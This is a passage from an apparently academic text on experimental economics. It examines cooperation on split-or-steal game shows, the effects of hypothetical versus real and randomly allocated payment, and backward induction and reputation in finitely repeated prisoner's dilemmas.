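Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012), in *Split or Steal?*, studied 574 finalists in 287 episodes. The average jackpot was £13,416, or more than $20,000, and the median was £4,300, about eleven weeks of median British pay. Of the finalists, 53% chose to split. Both split in 31% of the episodes, one stole from the other in 44%, and both stole and won nothing in 25%. In the final with the largest jackpot, a trainee accountant took the whole £100,150 from a collection agent who had chosen to split.

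Cooperation fell as the jackpot grew, but only at the lower end. Of the 94 people who played for £500 or less, 73% split. The rate then dropped to about 45% and stayed there, and van den Assem and colleagues could not reject a constant rate above £1,500. The mixed population described in the previous section would produce roughly this pattern. Only 94 people played for more than £25,000, so their cooperation rate is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction. Cooperation could easily have declined slowly at high stakes, but it did not collapse.

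A jackpot of £500 is more than a week's median pay and far more than most experiments offer, yet contestants shared such sums more readily than laboratory players usually share a few pounds. Burton-Chellew and West cite a 1988 laboratory version of the weak prisoner's dilemma in which 53% of 138 people cooperated. If people simply cooperated less as the absolute sum grew, the laboratory rate should be at least as high as the 73% on television.

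Van den Assem and colleagues call their finding "big peanuts". A few hundred pounds is a lot of money, but to someone who might have been playing for tens of thousands it looks too small to be worth stealing in front of an audience. If that is right, contestants' choices should depend on the jackpot they could have had as well as the actual one. Before each draw, the host announced the largest jackpot that the remaining balls could produce. Among contestants in the earliest episodes, doubling this maximum raised the chance of splitting by more than 12 percentage points, with the actual jackpot held constant. The effect shrank as more episodes aired and disappeared in the second half of the sample. Presumably, people who had watched the show knew what a normal jackpot was and no longer needed the host's figure to judge their own.

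The evidence for this second effect is thinner than for the first. Across all episodes, the maximum had no significant effect (p = 0.14), so the finding depends on separating early contestants from late ones. The maximum also depended partly on contestants' lies and votes over which balls survived, not just on luck. The relative account gets some support from outside the show. Post and colleagues built classroom versions of another game show, *Deal or No Deal*, with average prizes of €40 in one and €400 in the other. Within each version, students took fewer risks as the sums grew, but students in the two versions behaved much alike. Yamagishi's Tokyo players likewise seemed to judge each stake against the others they saw.

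### A second reading of the same show

Burton-Chellew and West analysed the first three series, which had 143 episodes and 286 contestants, half of whom split. They suggested that the effect of absolute and relative stakes may limit what small-stakes experiments can show. Van den Assem and colleagues found only limited support for the idea that cooperation falls when stakes become serious.

The two papers' results are closer than their conclusions. Both teams found that contestants split less often as the jackpot rose, and more often when it could have been larger. They differ on the shape of the decline, partly because Burton-Chellew and West fitted a curve that must keep falling as the jackpot rises. Van den Assem and colleagues had twice as many contestants and also counted the cooperation rate within each range of jackpots, so their plateau is the better description. Burton-Chellew and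 West had no data from later series, so they could not have seen the second effect fade.

The implications for laboratory work depend on why cooperation declines. If the absolute sum drives the decline, players in small-stakes experiments are like the contestants with the smallest jackpots, and their cooperation overstates what people would do for thousands by nearly 30 points. If the relative sum drives it, laboratory players are more like the contestants on the plateau, because they have no larger lost sum to compare with. About half of people cooperate in both places, which fits the relative explanation better, but a studio and a laboratory differ in too many ways for this to settle the matter.

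Burton-Chellew and West have evidence that the other team lacks, from private interviews the producers held with contestants before each game, when nobody could know the jackpot. In these interviews, 148 contestants stated clearly what they would do in the final. Seventy percent kept to their plan, so the jackpot cannot have changed the minds of most of these people. Of the 68 who had said they would split, 21 stole, and of the 80 who had said they would steal, 23 split.

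Both teams also studied what contestants said to each other before choosing. In the larger sample, contestants who explicitly promised to split were 31 percentage points more likely to do so than those who did not, and the smaller sample showed the same pattern. But their opponents hardly responded to these promises. Van den Assem and colleagues found that a promise made the other player slightly less likely to split, while Burton-Chellew and West found the reverse, and both effects were borderline significant. The payoffs may partly explain this weak response. A believable promise makes some people want to return the favor, but it also raises the expected profit from stealing, because stealing pays more than splitting only when the opponent splits.

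### Jackpots earned in a quiz

The American show *Friend or Foe?* used the same payoffs, with "friend" for split and "foe" for steal, but teams of two built their jackpots by answering trivia questions. List (2006) analyzed 117 of its games, in which the jackpot averaged $3,705. Half the players cooperated, and the size of the jackpot had a negligible effect on whether they did. Partners who had picked each other cooperated more.

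Oberholzer-Gee, Waldfogel and White (2003), in *Social Learning and Coordination in High-Stakes Games*, covered all 315 games. About 45% of players chose "friend", and the rate barely changed with the jackpot. The exception was the minimum jackpot of $200, where 61% of the 36 players cooperated, which resembles the British pattern at low jackpots. But the $200 players had answered no questions correctly, so the effect of a small jackpot can't be separated from the effect of having failed together.

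Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues used the jackpots to put a price on guilt. They supposed that a player who steals from a cooperator feels guilt worth $G$ dollars, and that a player who loses to a stealer feels a "sucker's dismay" worth $D$. If the other player will choose "foe" with probability $p$, then choosing "friend" is better when

$$G - \frac{p}{1-p}\,D > \frac{x}{2}$$

Since $D$ is positive, $G$ must exceed half the jackpot. The median jackpot among those who chose "friend" was about $2,700, which implies guilt worth at least $1,350 to the typical cooperator. This calculation assumes that nobody takes any pleasure in what a stealer wins. The player described above with $a$ at 0.4 splits at even odds while feeling far less guilt than that. The figure must also include the shame of stealing on camera, which a private deal would not involve.

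*Friend or Foe?* also gives the best evidence on learning from earlier episodes. The producers taped 40 episodes before any had aired and 65 more after the first season had aired. The share of contestants choosing "foe" rose from 49% in the first season to 58% in the second. Women playing against men chose it 48% of the time in the first season and 66% in the second, while women playing against women stayed at about 45%. Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues think that the later contestants had seen who tended to steal, and that many of them wanted to cooperate only with people likely to do the same. This is plausible, but the two seasons had different contestants, and van den Assem and colleagues looked for the same pattern in *Golden Balls* and did not find it.

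Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven studied a similar Dutch show, *Deelt ie 't of deelt ie 't niet?* ("Will he share or not?"), in 2010. Van den Assem and van Dolder report that cooperation there rose with the jackpot. About 40% of contestants promised to share without prompting, and they were about 50 percentage points more likely to share than those who made no promise. Nearly all the others promised to share when the host asked what they intended, but these promises did not predict whether they shared. An opponent's promise had at most a small effect. Contestants were marginally more likely to share after a spontaneous promise from the higher-scoring player, but not after one from the lower-scoring player.

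| | *Golden Balls* | *Friend or Foe?* | Dutch show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 287 | 315 | 69 |
| Mean jackpot | £13,416 | $3,314 | €2,977 |
| Players who cooperated | 53% | 45% | 43% |
| Source of the jackpot | Mostly luck | Quiz | Quiz |
| Cooperation as the jackpot rises | Falls, then levels off | Flat above $200 | Rises |

*Golden Balls* deserves the most weight on the question of stakes because, once the eleven balls were on the table, the jackpot depended only on the draw. People who do well in a quiz may be richer or older than people who do badly, and either could affect how willingly they share. In the American show, the teams with the largest jackpots had also spent longer together and had watched the losing teams make their choices. These differences could hide a real effect of stakes or create a false one, and there is no way to know which.

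### From the studio to ordinary life

Several features of these shows probably increased cooperation. A contestant who expected the other to steal could look generous by cooperating without losing any money, which is rarely possible outside a weak prisoner's dilemma. Most experiments find that people are more generous when others are watching, though some contestants may have dreaded looking foolish more than looking greedy. Contestants could also talk, and laboratory players cooperate more when their partners make promises. However, the prompted Dutch promises suggest that a promise often reveals a decision rather than causing it.

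Players probably also cooperated more because they had only just won the money, and a new jackpot must be easier to share than wages. In the first season of *Friend or Foe?*, each correct answer a player gave raised their chance of choosing "foe" by about 5 percentage points, perhaps because they felt entitled to what they had earned. This effect disappeared in the second season.

Other features of the shows discouraged cooperation. The shows were contests, and a contestant could tell friends afterwards that stealing was part of the game. Burton-Chellew and West cite an experiment in which about a third of players cooperated when a prisoner's dilemma was called the Wall Street Game, and about two thirds when it was called the Community Game. The voting in *Golden Balls* also left grudges. The 28 finalists who faced someone who had tried to vote them out were about 21 percentage points less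 likely to split.

Nobody knows which way the selection of contestants biased the results, since applicants might be unusually competitive or unusually sociable. Contestants had volunteered, producers had picked them for their personalities, and in *Golden Balls* they had also survived two votes. They were at least more varied than the students in most experiments, which matters because age made a large difference. At 20, men were 22 percentage points less likely to split than women, but the gap closed as men got older and eventually reversed. Students behaved like other people of their age and education.

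Because there are pressures in both directions, the cooperation rate of about half among contestants is weak evidence of how often people cooperate elsewhere. The comparison between jackpots within *Golden Balls* is safer, because the cameras, the conversation and the casting were the same for £50 as for £50,000. But viewers may think much worse of someone who steals £50,000 than of someone who steals £50, and this growing disapproval could be what holds cooperation at 45%. Van den Assem and colleagues reply that coworkers usually see one another's choices too. That is a fair defense for workplaces, but it doesn't cover a large private deal that nobody else will hear about.

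## Imaginary money, payment by lottery and money that was earned

Psychologists often ask people what they would do in a prisoner's dilemma or a public goods game and pay them the same whatever they answer. Economists call this hypothetical payment. It makes surveys of thousands of people affordable but breaks Smith's rule that earnings must depend on choices.

Without money at stake, people may think less carefully. Careless answers vary more, and in a game with two options they move the cooperation rate towards 50%. This raises the rate if few people would cooperate for real money and lowers it if most would.

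People may also become more generous, because giving imaginary money costs them nothing. In the earlier example of a player who gets a fixed satisfaction $w$ from cooperating, hypothetical payment is the case $k = 0$, so even the slightest wish to look decent is enough to make the player cooperate. Average cooperation should then rise, and fewer people should give nothing. Answers may even vary less than real choices do, if people who would have given different amounts of real money all choose the answer that looks fairest.

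If payment makes no difference, paid and hypothetical games should produce the same average and spread of choices, and someone who plays both should choose alike in both. Matching averages alone prove little, because opposite effects can cancel out. Suppose 70% of people would cooperate for real money. When the money is imaginary, generosity is free, so a third of the others would cooperate too, which raises the rate to 80%. But if a third of all players choose at random, cooperating half the time, the overall rate is two thirds of 80% plus a third of 50%, which is 70% again.

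### Public goods games without the money

*Economic Games on the Internet* found no significant effect of one-dollar stakes on public goods contributions. The study recruited 756 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short paid tasks. Everyone received 40 cents for taking part and played one of four games, either for points or for up to a dollar more. In the public goods game, which had a marginal per capita return of 0.5, people contributed an average of 67.7% of their endowment across the two conditions.

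Payment did matter in two of the other games. Unpaid dictators gave away 43.8% of their money and paid ones 33.2%, as we would expect if people are more generous when giving costs them nothing. In the ultimatum game, responders said in advance how they would answer every possible offer (the strategy method). Unpaid responders were more likely to answer inconsistently, accepting a low offer but refusing a higher one, which looks like carelessness.

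In the public goods game, contributions were neither higher on average nor more spread out without pay, but the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Each of its eight conditions had about 95 people. If contributions varied as much as assumed earlier for the Cape Town pupils, the experiment had about a one-in-three chance of missing an effect as large as the one on dictators.

Amir and colleagues knew of no earlier comparison of this kind in a public goods game, but Gillis and Hettler (2007) had made one in *Hypothetical and Real Incentives in the Ultimatum Game*. They used a game designed by James Andreoni, in which three players each contribute 0 to 7 tokens and read their earnings from a table. A self-interested player who expects the other two to give three tokens each should also give three, while the group does best when everyone gives six. Economics students played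 6 to 10 rounds with changing partners. The 57 unpaid students gave 2.90 tokens on average, and the 23 paid students gave 2.65.

After adjusting for the round, Gillis and Hettler estimated that paid students gave 0.31 tokens less, a difference that was not significant. Their standard error implies a 95% interval from 0.91 less to 0.28 more. Only one session used real money, and the unpaid sessions ranged from 2.73 to 3.21 tokens, so ordinary differences between sessions could produce a gap of this size.

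Average contributions in Andreoni's game are also a poor way to detect random play, because self-interest calls for three tokens and random choice averages 3.5. The spread of contributions is more informative, and it barely changed with pay. The standard deviation was 1.95 tokens without pay and 1.89 with it, compared with 2.29 for purely random choice.

In *Monetary vs. hypothetical incentives*, Drouvelis, Ioannidis and Kallbekken ran a standard public goods game and one in which players could punish each other, each with real and with hypothetical payoffs. Real payment changed behavior in the standard game but not in the one with punishment. They have released only an abstract, which doesn't give the direction or size of the effect, so we can't yet tell from their result whether hypothetical payoffs make choices noisier or make people more generous because giving costs them nothing.

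The punishment result is surprising given the ultimatum game that Gillis and Hettler also ran. Rejecting an offer punishes the proposer, and unpaid proposers offered $3.41 out of $10, less than the $4.00 that paid proposers offered. Gillis and Hettler suggest that proposers worry less about rejection when they have no money to lose. By that reasoning, the threat of punishment should also be weaker in an unpaid public goods game. But the ultimatum game had only 12 paid proposers, and first-round offers did not differ significantly.

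### Treasure chests

Locey, Jones and Rachlin (2011), in *Real and hypothetical rewards in self-control and social discounting*, tested whether imaginary money motivates people to learn. They had 150 students open treasure chests on a computer for 40 turns. A red key let a student take either three or four nickels, and a green key only one or two. Taking the smaller amount earned a red key for the next turn, and taking the larger earned a green one.

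These are the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma against a partner who copies the player's last move, although the students knew there was no partner. A student who always took the smaller amount would finish with $6.00, and one who always took the larger amount would finish with $4.10. One group played for real nickels, another for imaginary nickels, and a third for imaginary $100 bills. Half of each group played a version with larger rewards for cooperating.

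All the groups learned to cooperate more. Cooperative choices rose from 44% in the first ten turns to 73% in the last ten. Students playing for real nickels cooperated least and those playing for imaginary $100 bills cooperated most, but the differences were under ten percentage points and were statistically significant in only one of the analyses. So imaginary money did not stop people from paying attention. The experiment has no bearing on unrewarded generosity, because a student's cooperation benefited only that same student, one turn later.

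Hypothetical pay is a poorer substitute for real pay when a task takes effort. Drobner, Goerg and Kopsacheilis (2026), in *Real incentives really matter*, found that hypothetical pay, even in enormous sums, made people work only a little harder, and much less hard than real pay did. Opening the better chest takes no more effort than opening the worse one. Choosing a contribution isn't tiring either, although working out how it affects everyone's earnings may be.

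### The same students, with and without pay

The best evidence on the prisoner's dilemma itself comes from Fallucchi, Marietta Leina and Quercia (2026), in *Validating a survey measure of conditional cooperation*. In an online survey, they asked 259 students in Verona about an imaginary game, and the same students played for money in the laboratory at least a week later. Each student said what they would do if the other player cooperated and if the other player defected. Conditional cooperators match the other player's choice, free riders defect either way, and full cooperators cooperate either way. A few students did the opposite of the other player.

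| Type in the survey | Students | Conditional cooperator when paid | Free rider when paid | Other type when paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 214 | 176 | 34 | 4 |
| Free rider | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Full cooperator | 21 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Opposite of the other player | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Of the students, 187 (72%) kept the same type. Because most students were conditional cooperators both times, 66% would have matched by chance if the two sets of answers had been unrelated, with the same proportions of each type. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.18.

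Of the 72 students who changed, 34 went from conditional cooperator to free rider, and only 11 went the other way. Free riders rose from 8% to 19% of the group. This is the shift we would expect if people are more generous when generosity costs them nothing. Real money increased free riding even though defecting on a cooperator gained only 4 euros in the paid game, compared with 10 in the imaginary one.

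The games also differed in presentation. The survey told a story about two people who could send each other money, while the laboratory used a table of payoffs and a comprehension quiz. Some students would probably have changed their answers even if both games had been paid, but nobody played the paid game twice, so their number is unknown. Forgetfulness or a change of mood should move people in both directions, though, so the money or the new presentation probably explains why more students switched to free riding than away from it.

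Fallucchi and colleagues conclude that a well-designed hypothetical game can reliably replace a paid one. That is fair for the overall share of conditional cooperators, which was 83% in the survey and 78% in the laboratory, but too strong for individuals. Of those who claimed to be conditional cooperators, 82% proved to be, but so did 58% of those who had given any other answer. Only 8 of the 48 students who free rode for money had said that they would.

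### What people think "hypothetical" means

Researchers have tested hypothetical payment most often in the dictator game. In *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025) asked 1,195 people in Britain to divide £1 with a stranger online. They paid everyone in one group, one person in ten in another, and nobody in a third. The average gift was about 42% in all three groups. When they repeated the experiment with £5 and 308 people, the average gift was 31.4% among those sure of payment, 42.4% among those with a one-in-ten chance, and 41.1% among those who were unpaid.

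Unpaid gifts were less scattered than fully paid ones at both stakes, the opposite of what we would expect if unpaid choices were noisier. In the £1 game, more unpaid than fully paid people gave about half, and slightly fewer gave everything away. *Economic Games on the Internet* had found that gifts were more scattered when nobody was paid. Fully paid people were more selfish only when the sum was £5. The £5 experiment was run four years later, with older participants and without the two tasks that had preceded the £1 game, so comparing payment methods within each experiment is safer than comparing £1 with £5.

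The researchers then checked whether people understood that they would not be paid. They gave 299 new participants one of three sets of instructions for an unpaid £5 game and asked how likely it was that anyone would receive real money.

| Wording of the instructions | Average estimated chance of real payment | Share who expected no real payment |
|---|---|---|
| "Imagine" the decision | 40% | 10% |
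| Payments are "hypothetical" | 30% | Under 30% |
| The money "is not real" | 10% | 70% |

Nearly everyone passed an attention check, so most of them had probably read the instructions and not believed them, or not understood them.

Participants' confusion about whether they will be paid weakens the evidence from earlier studies that found no difference between real and hypothetical pay. If people who know they are unpaid give ten points more, but only 30% of the unpaid group know it and the rest behave as if they were paid, the experiment will show a difference of three points. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026), the published version of the study, suggests that this confusion may explain why the two kinds of payment often produce similar results.

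The same data suggest that the problem is smaller than the 30% figure implies. People who thought payment was possible but not certain gave about as much as people who expected none, and only 18 of the 299 were sure of being paid. But the wording of the instructions did affect giving. People who read that the money was not real gave £2.03 on average, compared with £1.64 among those who read that payments were hypothetical. Because the instructions were assigned at random, this is better evidence than the comparison between people with different beliefs.

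The three cooperation experiments with null results used clear instructions. Amir and colleagues admitted only people who correctly answered questions about their pay. Gillis and Hettler told students that they would not receive the payoffs, and Locey and colleagues told theirs that the money was not real, the wording that worked best in the British test. Confusion is therefore a poor explanation for these results, and small samples and small sums are better ones. If £1 is too little to change what people give in a dictator game, a dollar may be too little to change contributions to a public good, and comparing a dollar with no pay would reveal little about the effect of larger sums.

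The dictator results may not carry over to social dilemmas. A dictator who gives away a pound loses a pound, so a player who values other people's money at $a$ times their own would give only if $a$ was above 1. In the four-person public goods game, the threshold was a third. If $a$ is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, two thirds of people contribute to the public good for real money. Making generosity free can then change the behavior of only the remaining third, whereas in the dictator game it could change everyone's.

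Expectations could have the opposite effect. Unlike dictators, conditional cooperators have to guess what others will do. If unpaid players expect the others to be more generous as well, they may raise their own contributions to match. A large difference between paid and unpaid dictators could therefore accompany either a small or a large difference in a public goods game, so more direct comparisons like the one by Drouvelis and colleagues would be useful.

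### Paying one round or one player

Experimenters often have people make many decisions and then pay for one of them, drawn at random, as a compromise between paying for all of them and paying for none. Charness, Gneezy and Halladay (2016), in *Experimental methods*, describe the usual form, in which the experimenter raises the stakes to make up for the lower chance that any one decision counts. If one decision in 20 is paid, a £1 payoff has an expected value of 5 pence, so the experimenter offers £20 instead.

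Paying for one randomly drawn round avoids some problems of paying for every round. When every round is paid, a player who has already earned a lot may care less about the next pound, and a player who took a risk in one round may play safe in another to balance it. With a single paid round, players can treat each decision as the only one, because whatever they choose elsewhere, their best choice in a round is the one they would want if that round were drawn.

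The reasoning for paying players for one randomly drawn round fails when rounds affect each other and the game has no fixed end. In an indefinitely repeated game, play continues after each round with a known probability, say 75%. A player who is paid for every round should give the second round 75% of the weight of the first, because that is its chance of happening. If the experimenter instead pays for one completed round drawn at random, a later round gets even less weight, because it must be reached and then drawn from all the completed rounds.

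| Round | Weight if every round pays | Weight if only the last round pays | Weight if one random round pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

The later rounds together are worth three times as much as the first when every round pays, but only 1.16 times as much when one random round pays. Suppose defecting earns a player 15 extra now but loses them 10 in every later round, because the partner stops cooperating. If every round pays, the player would lose 30 to gain 15, so cooperating is better. If one random round pays, they would lose less than 12 to gain 15, so they should defect.

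Sherstyuk, Tarui and Saijo (2012), in *Payment schemes in infinite-horizon experimental games*, derived this bias towards the present and found support for it in laboratory prisoner's dilemmas. Paying only for the last round avoids it, because the chance that a given round is the last falls by the same 25% with each round. Paying for every round also avoids it, but only if players are indifferent to risk. Chandrasekhar and Xandri (2022), in *A note on payments in the lab for infinite horizon dynamic games*, likewise argue that paying for all rounds or for a random one typically gives players preferences that differ from those in the game the experimenter wants to study. An experiment that pays for one random round may therefore find too little cooperation.

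Randomly choosing which players to pay, rather than which rounds, keeps the payoffs in the same order but makes each one less likely. The evidence on whether this changes behavior is mixed. Clot and colleagues (2018) found in *Shall we pay all?* that dictators behaved much the same whether everyone or only a random subset was paid, while unpaid dictators were less often selfish and more often split the money equally. Gillis and Hettler cite Bolle (1990), who found that paying a random subset worked in the ultimatum game, and Sefton (1992), who found that dictators were more generous under random payment.

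The results of the British £5 experiment match Sefton's. A one-in-ten chance of £5 is worth 50 pence on average, and people with that chance gave as much as people with no chance of payment. Brañas-Garza and colleagues think that people respond to the expected sum once it is large enough to notice. But nobody in their study had a one-in-ten chance of £50, so they cannot tell whether the small expected sum or the long odds made people generous. If it was the long odds, the people who made the charity pledges described earlier, from a prize they had not yet won, might have given less of a prize they already had.

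### Money that players worked for

Laboratory players, like game-show contestants, mostly risk money they have just received. A clean test of whether they would be more careful with earned money would give everyone the same endowment and game, and randomly assign some players to work for the money first.

Chance did not decide who earned more in the quiz on *Friend or Foe?*, so it was not such a test. In *A Real Effort vs. Standard Public Goods Experiment*, Schütze and Wichardt (2023) compared a real-effort public goods game with an ordinary one. Average contributions were lower in the effort game, and more people gave everything or nothing. The lower average fits the idea that people are more reluctant to give up what they have worked for.

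People may still be happy to contribute effort. Lin, in *Give Effort or Give Money*, compared contributions of effort and money. Being able to give effort raised contributions at the start, while being able to give money slowed their decline over later rounds. Lin also found that people thought about contributions as proportions, not absolute amounts. That would help explain why multiplying everyone's endowment changes so little, but it leaves open whether people think a smaller proportion is fair when the endowment is their own pay. Until a clean test settles that, laboratory contributions are a better guide to how people use a bonus than to how they use their salary.

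## When players know which round of a prisoner's dilemma is the last

The RAND players knew that round 100 was the last. John Nash pointed out that conditional cooperation would have been a true equilibrium without that fixed ending. Many later experiments also used finitely repeated games, in which the same partners play a number of rounds that everyone knows in advance. If an announced ending discourages cooperation, these games understate how much people cooperate in relationships with no set end.

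### The argument from the last round

Any prisoner's dilemma can be rescaled so that mutual cooperation earns each player 1 and mutual defection earns 0. A lone defector then earns $1+g$ and a lone cooperator earns $-l$. In the earlier notation, $g = (T-R)/(R-P)$ is the gain from defecting against a cooperator, and $l = (P-S)/(R-P)$ is the loss from cooperating with a defector. The two-person public goods game with $m = 0.75$ has $g = l = 0.5$.

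Suppose two people play such a game for ten rounds. Backward induction, the reasoning that tells a self-interested player to end the centipede game at once, goes like this:

1. In round 10, nothing a player does can affect a later round. Defecting earns $g$ more if the partner cooperates and $l$ more if the partner defects, so both players defect.
2. In round 9, both players know that they will defect in round 10 whatever happens now. Cooperating cannot earn any goodwill, so both defect again.
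3. The same reasoning applies to round 8, then to round 7, and so on back to round 1.

Both players earn nothing, although ten rounds of cooperation would have paid each of them 10.

The argument has three premises. Players are self-interested, which here means that they want only to earn as much as possible themselves. They are rational, so they choose whatever earns the most given what they believe. And both facts are common knowledge: each player knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. (The number of rounds has to be common knowledge too.)

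The argument for defecting requires more of this knowledge in earlier rounds. A player needs only self-interest and rationality to defect in round 10. To defect in round 9, they must also believe that their partner is self-interested and rational, and to defect in round 8, they must believe that their partner believes the same of them. Defecting in round 1 takes nine layers of belief. A player who is sure of only two layers has this reason to defect only in the last three rounds.

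Every explanation of the cooperation that experimenters observe gives up at least one premise.

| Why players might cooperate early on | Premise it gives up |
|---|---|
| They care about the partner's earnings, or about fairness | Self-interest |
| They settle for earning nearly as much as possible | Rationality, in its strict form |
| They look only a few rounds ahead | Rationality |
| They suspect that the partner may return cooperation regardless of the money | Common knowledge of self-interest and rationality |
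| They are slightly unsure what the partner knows about the number of rounds | Common knowledge of the length of the game |

Concern for others cannot fully explain cooperation in these games. A player who valued the partner's earnings would have the same reason to cooperate in round 10 as in round 1, yet cooperation in the last round usually falls to around 10% or less once players have some experience. Conditional cooperators, who cooperate if they expect their partners to, might defect at the end because they expect their partners to defect. But Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, cite two experiments that separated conditional cooperation from strategic cooperation, and both found mainly strategic motives.

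The last explanation in the table requires very little uncertainty. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible in equilibrium.

### A partner who might reciprocate

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, kept the players rational and self-interested but dropped the assumption that this was common knowledge. Suppose one player, Bob, is nearly sure that the other, Ann, is self-interested, but thinks there is a small chance $\delta$ that she can only play tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying his previous move.

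Suppose Ann is self-interested. If she defects when tit for tat would cooperate, Bob learns that she is. By backward induction, both players then defect until the end, and she gets at most a single payoff of $1+g$. If she imitates tit for tat instead, Bob cannot tell whether she is self-interested or a tit-for-tat player.

Bob can always cooperate until Ann defects and then defect for good. With $n$ rounds left, this strategy is worth at least $\delta n - l$ to him, because he earns $n$ if she plays tit for tat and loses at most $l$ if she does not. When $n$ is large, this is well above zero, so Bob wants to cooperate. Ann foresees this, so she keeps imitating tit for tat until few rounds remain.

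Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit, which depends on $\delta$ and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. When $g = l = 1$, in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players, nobody defects while more than $3 + 8/\delta$ rounds remain. If Bob thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of tit for tat, this threshold is 83 rounds.

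The proof therefore guarantees cooperation in most of a thousand-round game but none in a ten-round game with these payoffs, even if Bob is almost certain that Ann plays tit for tat. Kreps and colleagues point out that the proof's limit on the number of rounds with defection is much higher than necessary. In one of their examples, it allows defection in the last ten rounds when Bob is completely certain of this, although he would then defect only in the last round.

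Players can cooperate even if neither believes the other is committed to tit for tat. Ann may be self-interested and Bob may know it, but if she is not sure that he knows, she will still imitate tit for tat in the hope of fooling him. He will pretend to be fooled because he also earns more that way.

However, whether doubt sustains cooperation depends on the kind of doubt. If Bob thinks Ann may prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting him, but everyone knows that Bob is self-interested, both defect in every round. If each has this doubt about the other, cooperation until near the end is one equilibrium, but in others cooperation never lasts.

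Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model by varying the chance of meeting a tit-for-tat partner. One group played twenty ten-round games against other people. Two more groups played the same games, one with a 50% chance that the partner was a computer playing tit for tat and the other with a 0.1% chance. A fourth group played 200 one-shot games with changing partners. Cooperation was highest in the group with the 50% chance and lowest in the one-shot games. By the end of the session, more than 60% of people in each ten-round group cooperated in the first round and under 10% in the last. The model predicts roughly this pattern.

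Two later experiments that Embrey and colleagues review fit the model less well. Cooper and colleagues (1996) also found more cooperation in ten-round games than in one-shot ones, but some people cooperated in the one-shot games, where a reputation has no use. Cox and colleagues (2015) showed first movers how their partner had behaved in an earlier game. This should have removed much of the doubt that the model relies on, yet cooperation rose.

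### How likely a cooperative partner has to be

Players in a laboratory are unlikely to work out such equilibria. Embrey and colleagues use a simpler measure of how attractive cooperation is, which they adapted from research on games without a fixed end. They suppose that a player considers only two plans for a game of $H$ rounds: always defect, or cooperate until the partner defects and then defect for the rest of the game. The player's total earnings are:

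| | Partner cooperates until defected on | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate until the partner defects** | $H$ | $-l$ |
| **Always defect** | $1+g$ | 0 |

If the chance of a cooperative partner is $p$, cooperating earns more on average when

$$pH - (1-p)\,l > p\,(1+g), \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{l}{(H-1)+l-g}$$

When $g = l = 1$, cooperating with a cooperative partner in an eight-round game earns 8 and defecting earns 2, a difference of 6. With a defector, cooperating earns 1 less than defecting. Cooperating therefore earns more on average if the chance of a cooperative partner is above 1/7. In a four-round game the difference with a cooperative partner is only 2, so the chance has to be above 1/3. In a one-shot game defecting always earns more. By the same formula, cooperation was worth trying for the two men at RAND if one saw more than a 2% chance of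 a cooperative partner and the other more than a 3% chance.

A longer game makes cooperation more attractive because the gain from mutual cooperation grows with every round, while a defector can exploit a conditional cooperator only once. The formula measures the risk of starting to cooperate. It is not an equilibrium calculation, since a player who expects a conditional cooperator would do even better by defecting in the last round.

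Embrey and colleagues first applied the formula to the raw data from five earlier experiments with 340 participants. In the last game people played, 13 or 14% cooperated in the first round if the game had two rounds, about a third if it had four, and between 63% and 93% if it had eight or ten. Many researchers had attributed this pattern to the difficulty of reasoning back through many rounds. But once the analysis included how likely a partner must be to cooperate for cooperation to be worthwhile, the effect of each extra round on first-round cooperation fell from 3 percentage points to 1. This is only suggestive, because the longer games nearly always required a lower chance of a cooperative partner.

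Their own experiment separated the two explanations. New York University students played 20 or 30 games, each with a new partner. Each player earned 51 units a round if both cooperated and 39 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 63 and the cooperator 22 in the "easy" version, and 87 and 5 in the "difficult" version. Some students played four-round games and others eight-round games.

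The payoffs made the required chance 41% in both the difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game. If long chains of reasoning keep people from defecting, the eight-round game should still produce more cooperation.

| Game | Required chance of a cooperative partner | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
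| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

First-round cooperation in the two middle games was identical over the first 15 games, and the difference between them was not statistically significant in either half of the sessions. It was significant in only a few individual games, with the easy version ahead in the earlier ones and the difficult version ahead in the later ones. Embrey and colleagues conclude that the length of the game matters mainly because it changes the value of cooperating. That seems right for the large differences in the table. But the gap between the two middle games had grown to 12 points by the second half, and with only three sessions for each game, a real effect of that size could easily go undetected, so length may have some effect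 of its own.

The stakes were tiny. In most sessions a unit was worth 0.3 cents, so a student gained 3.6 cents a round by defecting on a cooperator in the easy version and 10.8 cents in the difficult one. The students still responded strongly to this difference.

### What players learn from one game to the next

Earlier experimenters disagreed about whether people defect sooner with experience. Selten and Stoecker (1986) ran 25 ten-round games and estimated the round in which players intended to first defect. The average fell from 9.2 in the thirteenth game to 7.4 in the last. Andreoni and Miller found that defection came later with experience, with the first defection moving from before round 2 in the opening game to after round 5 in the final one.

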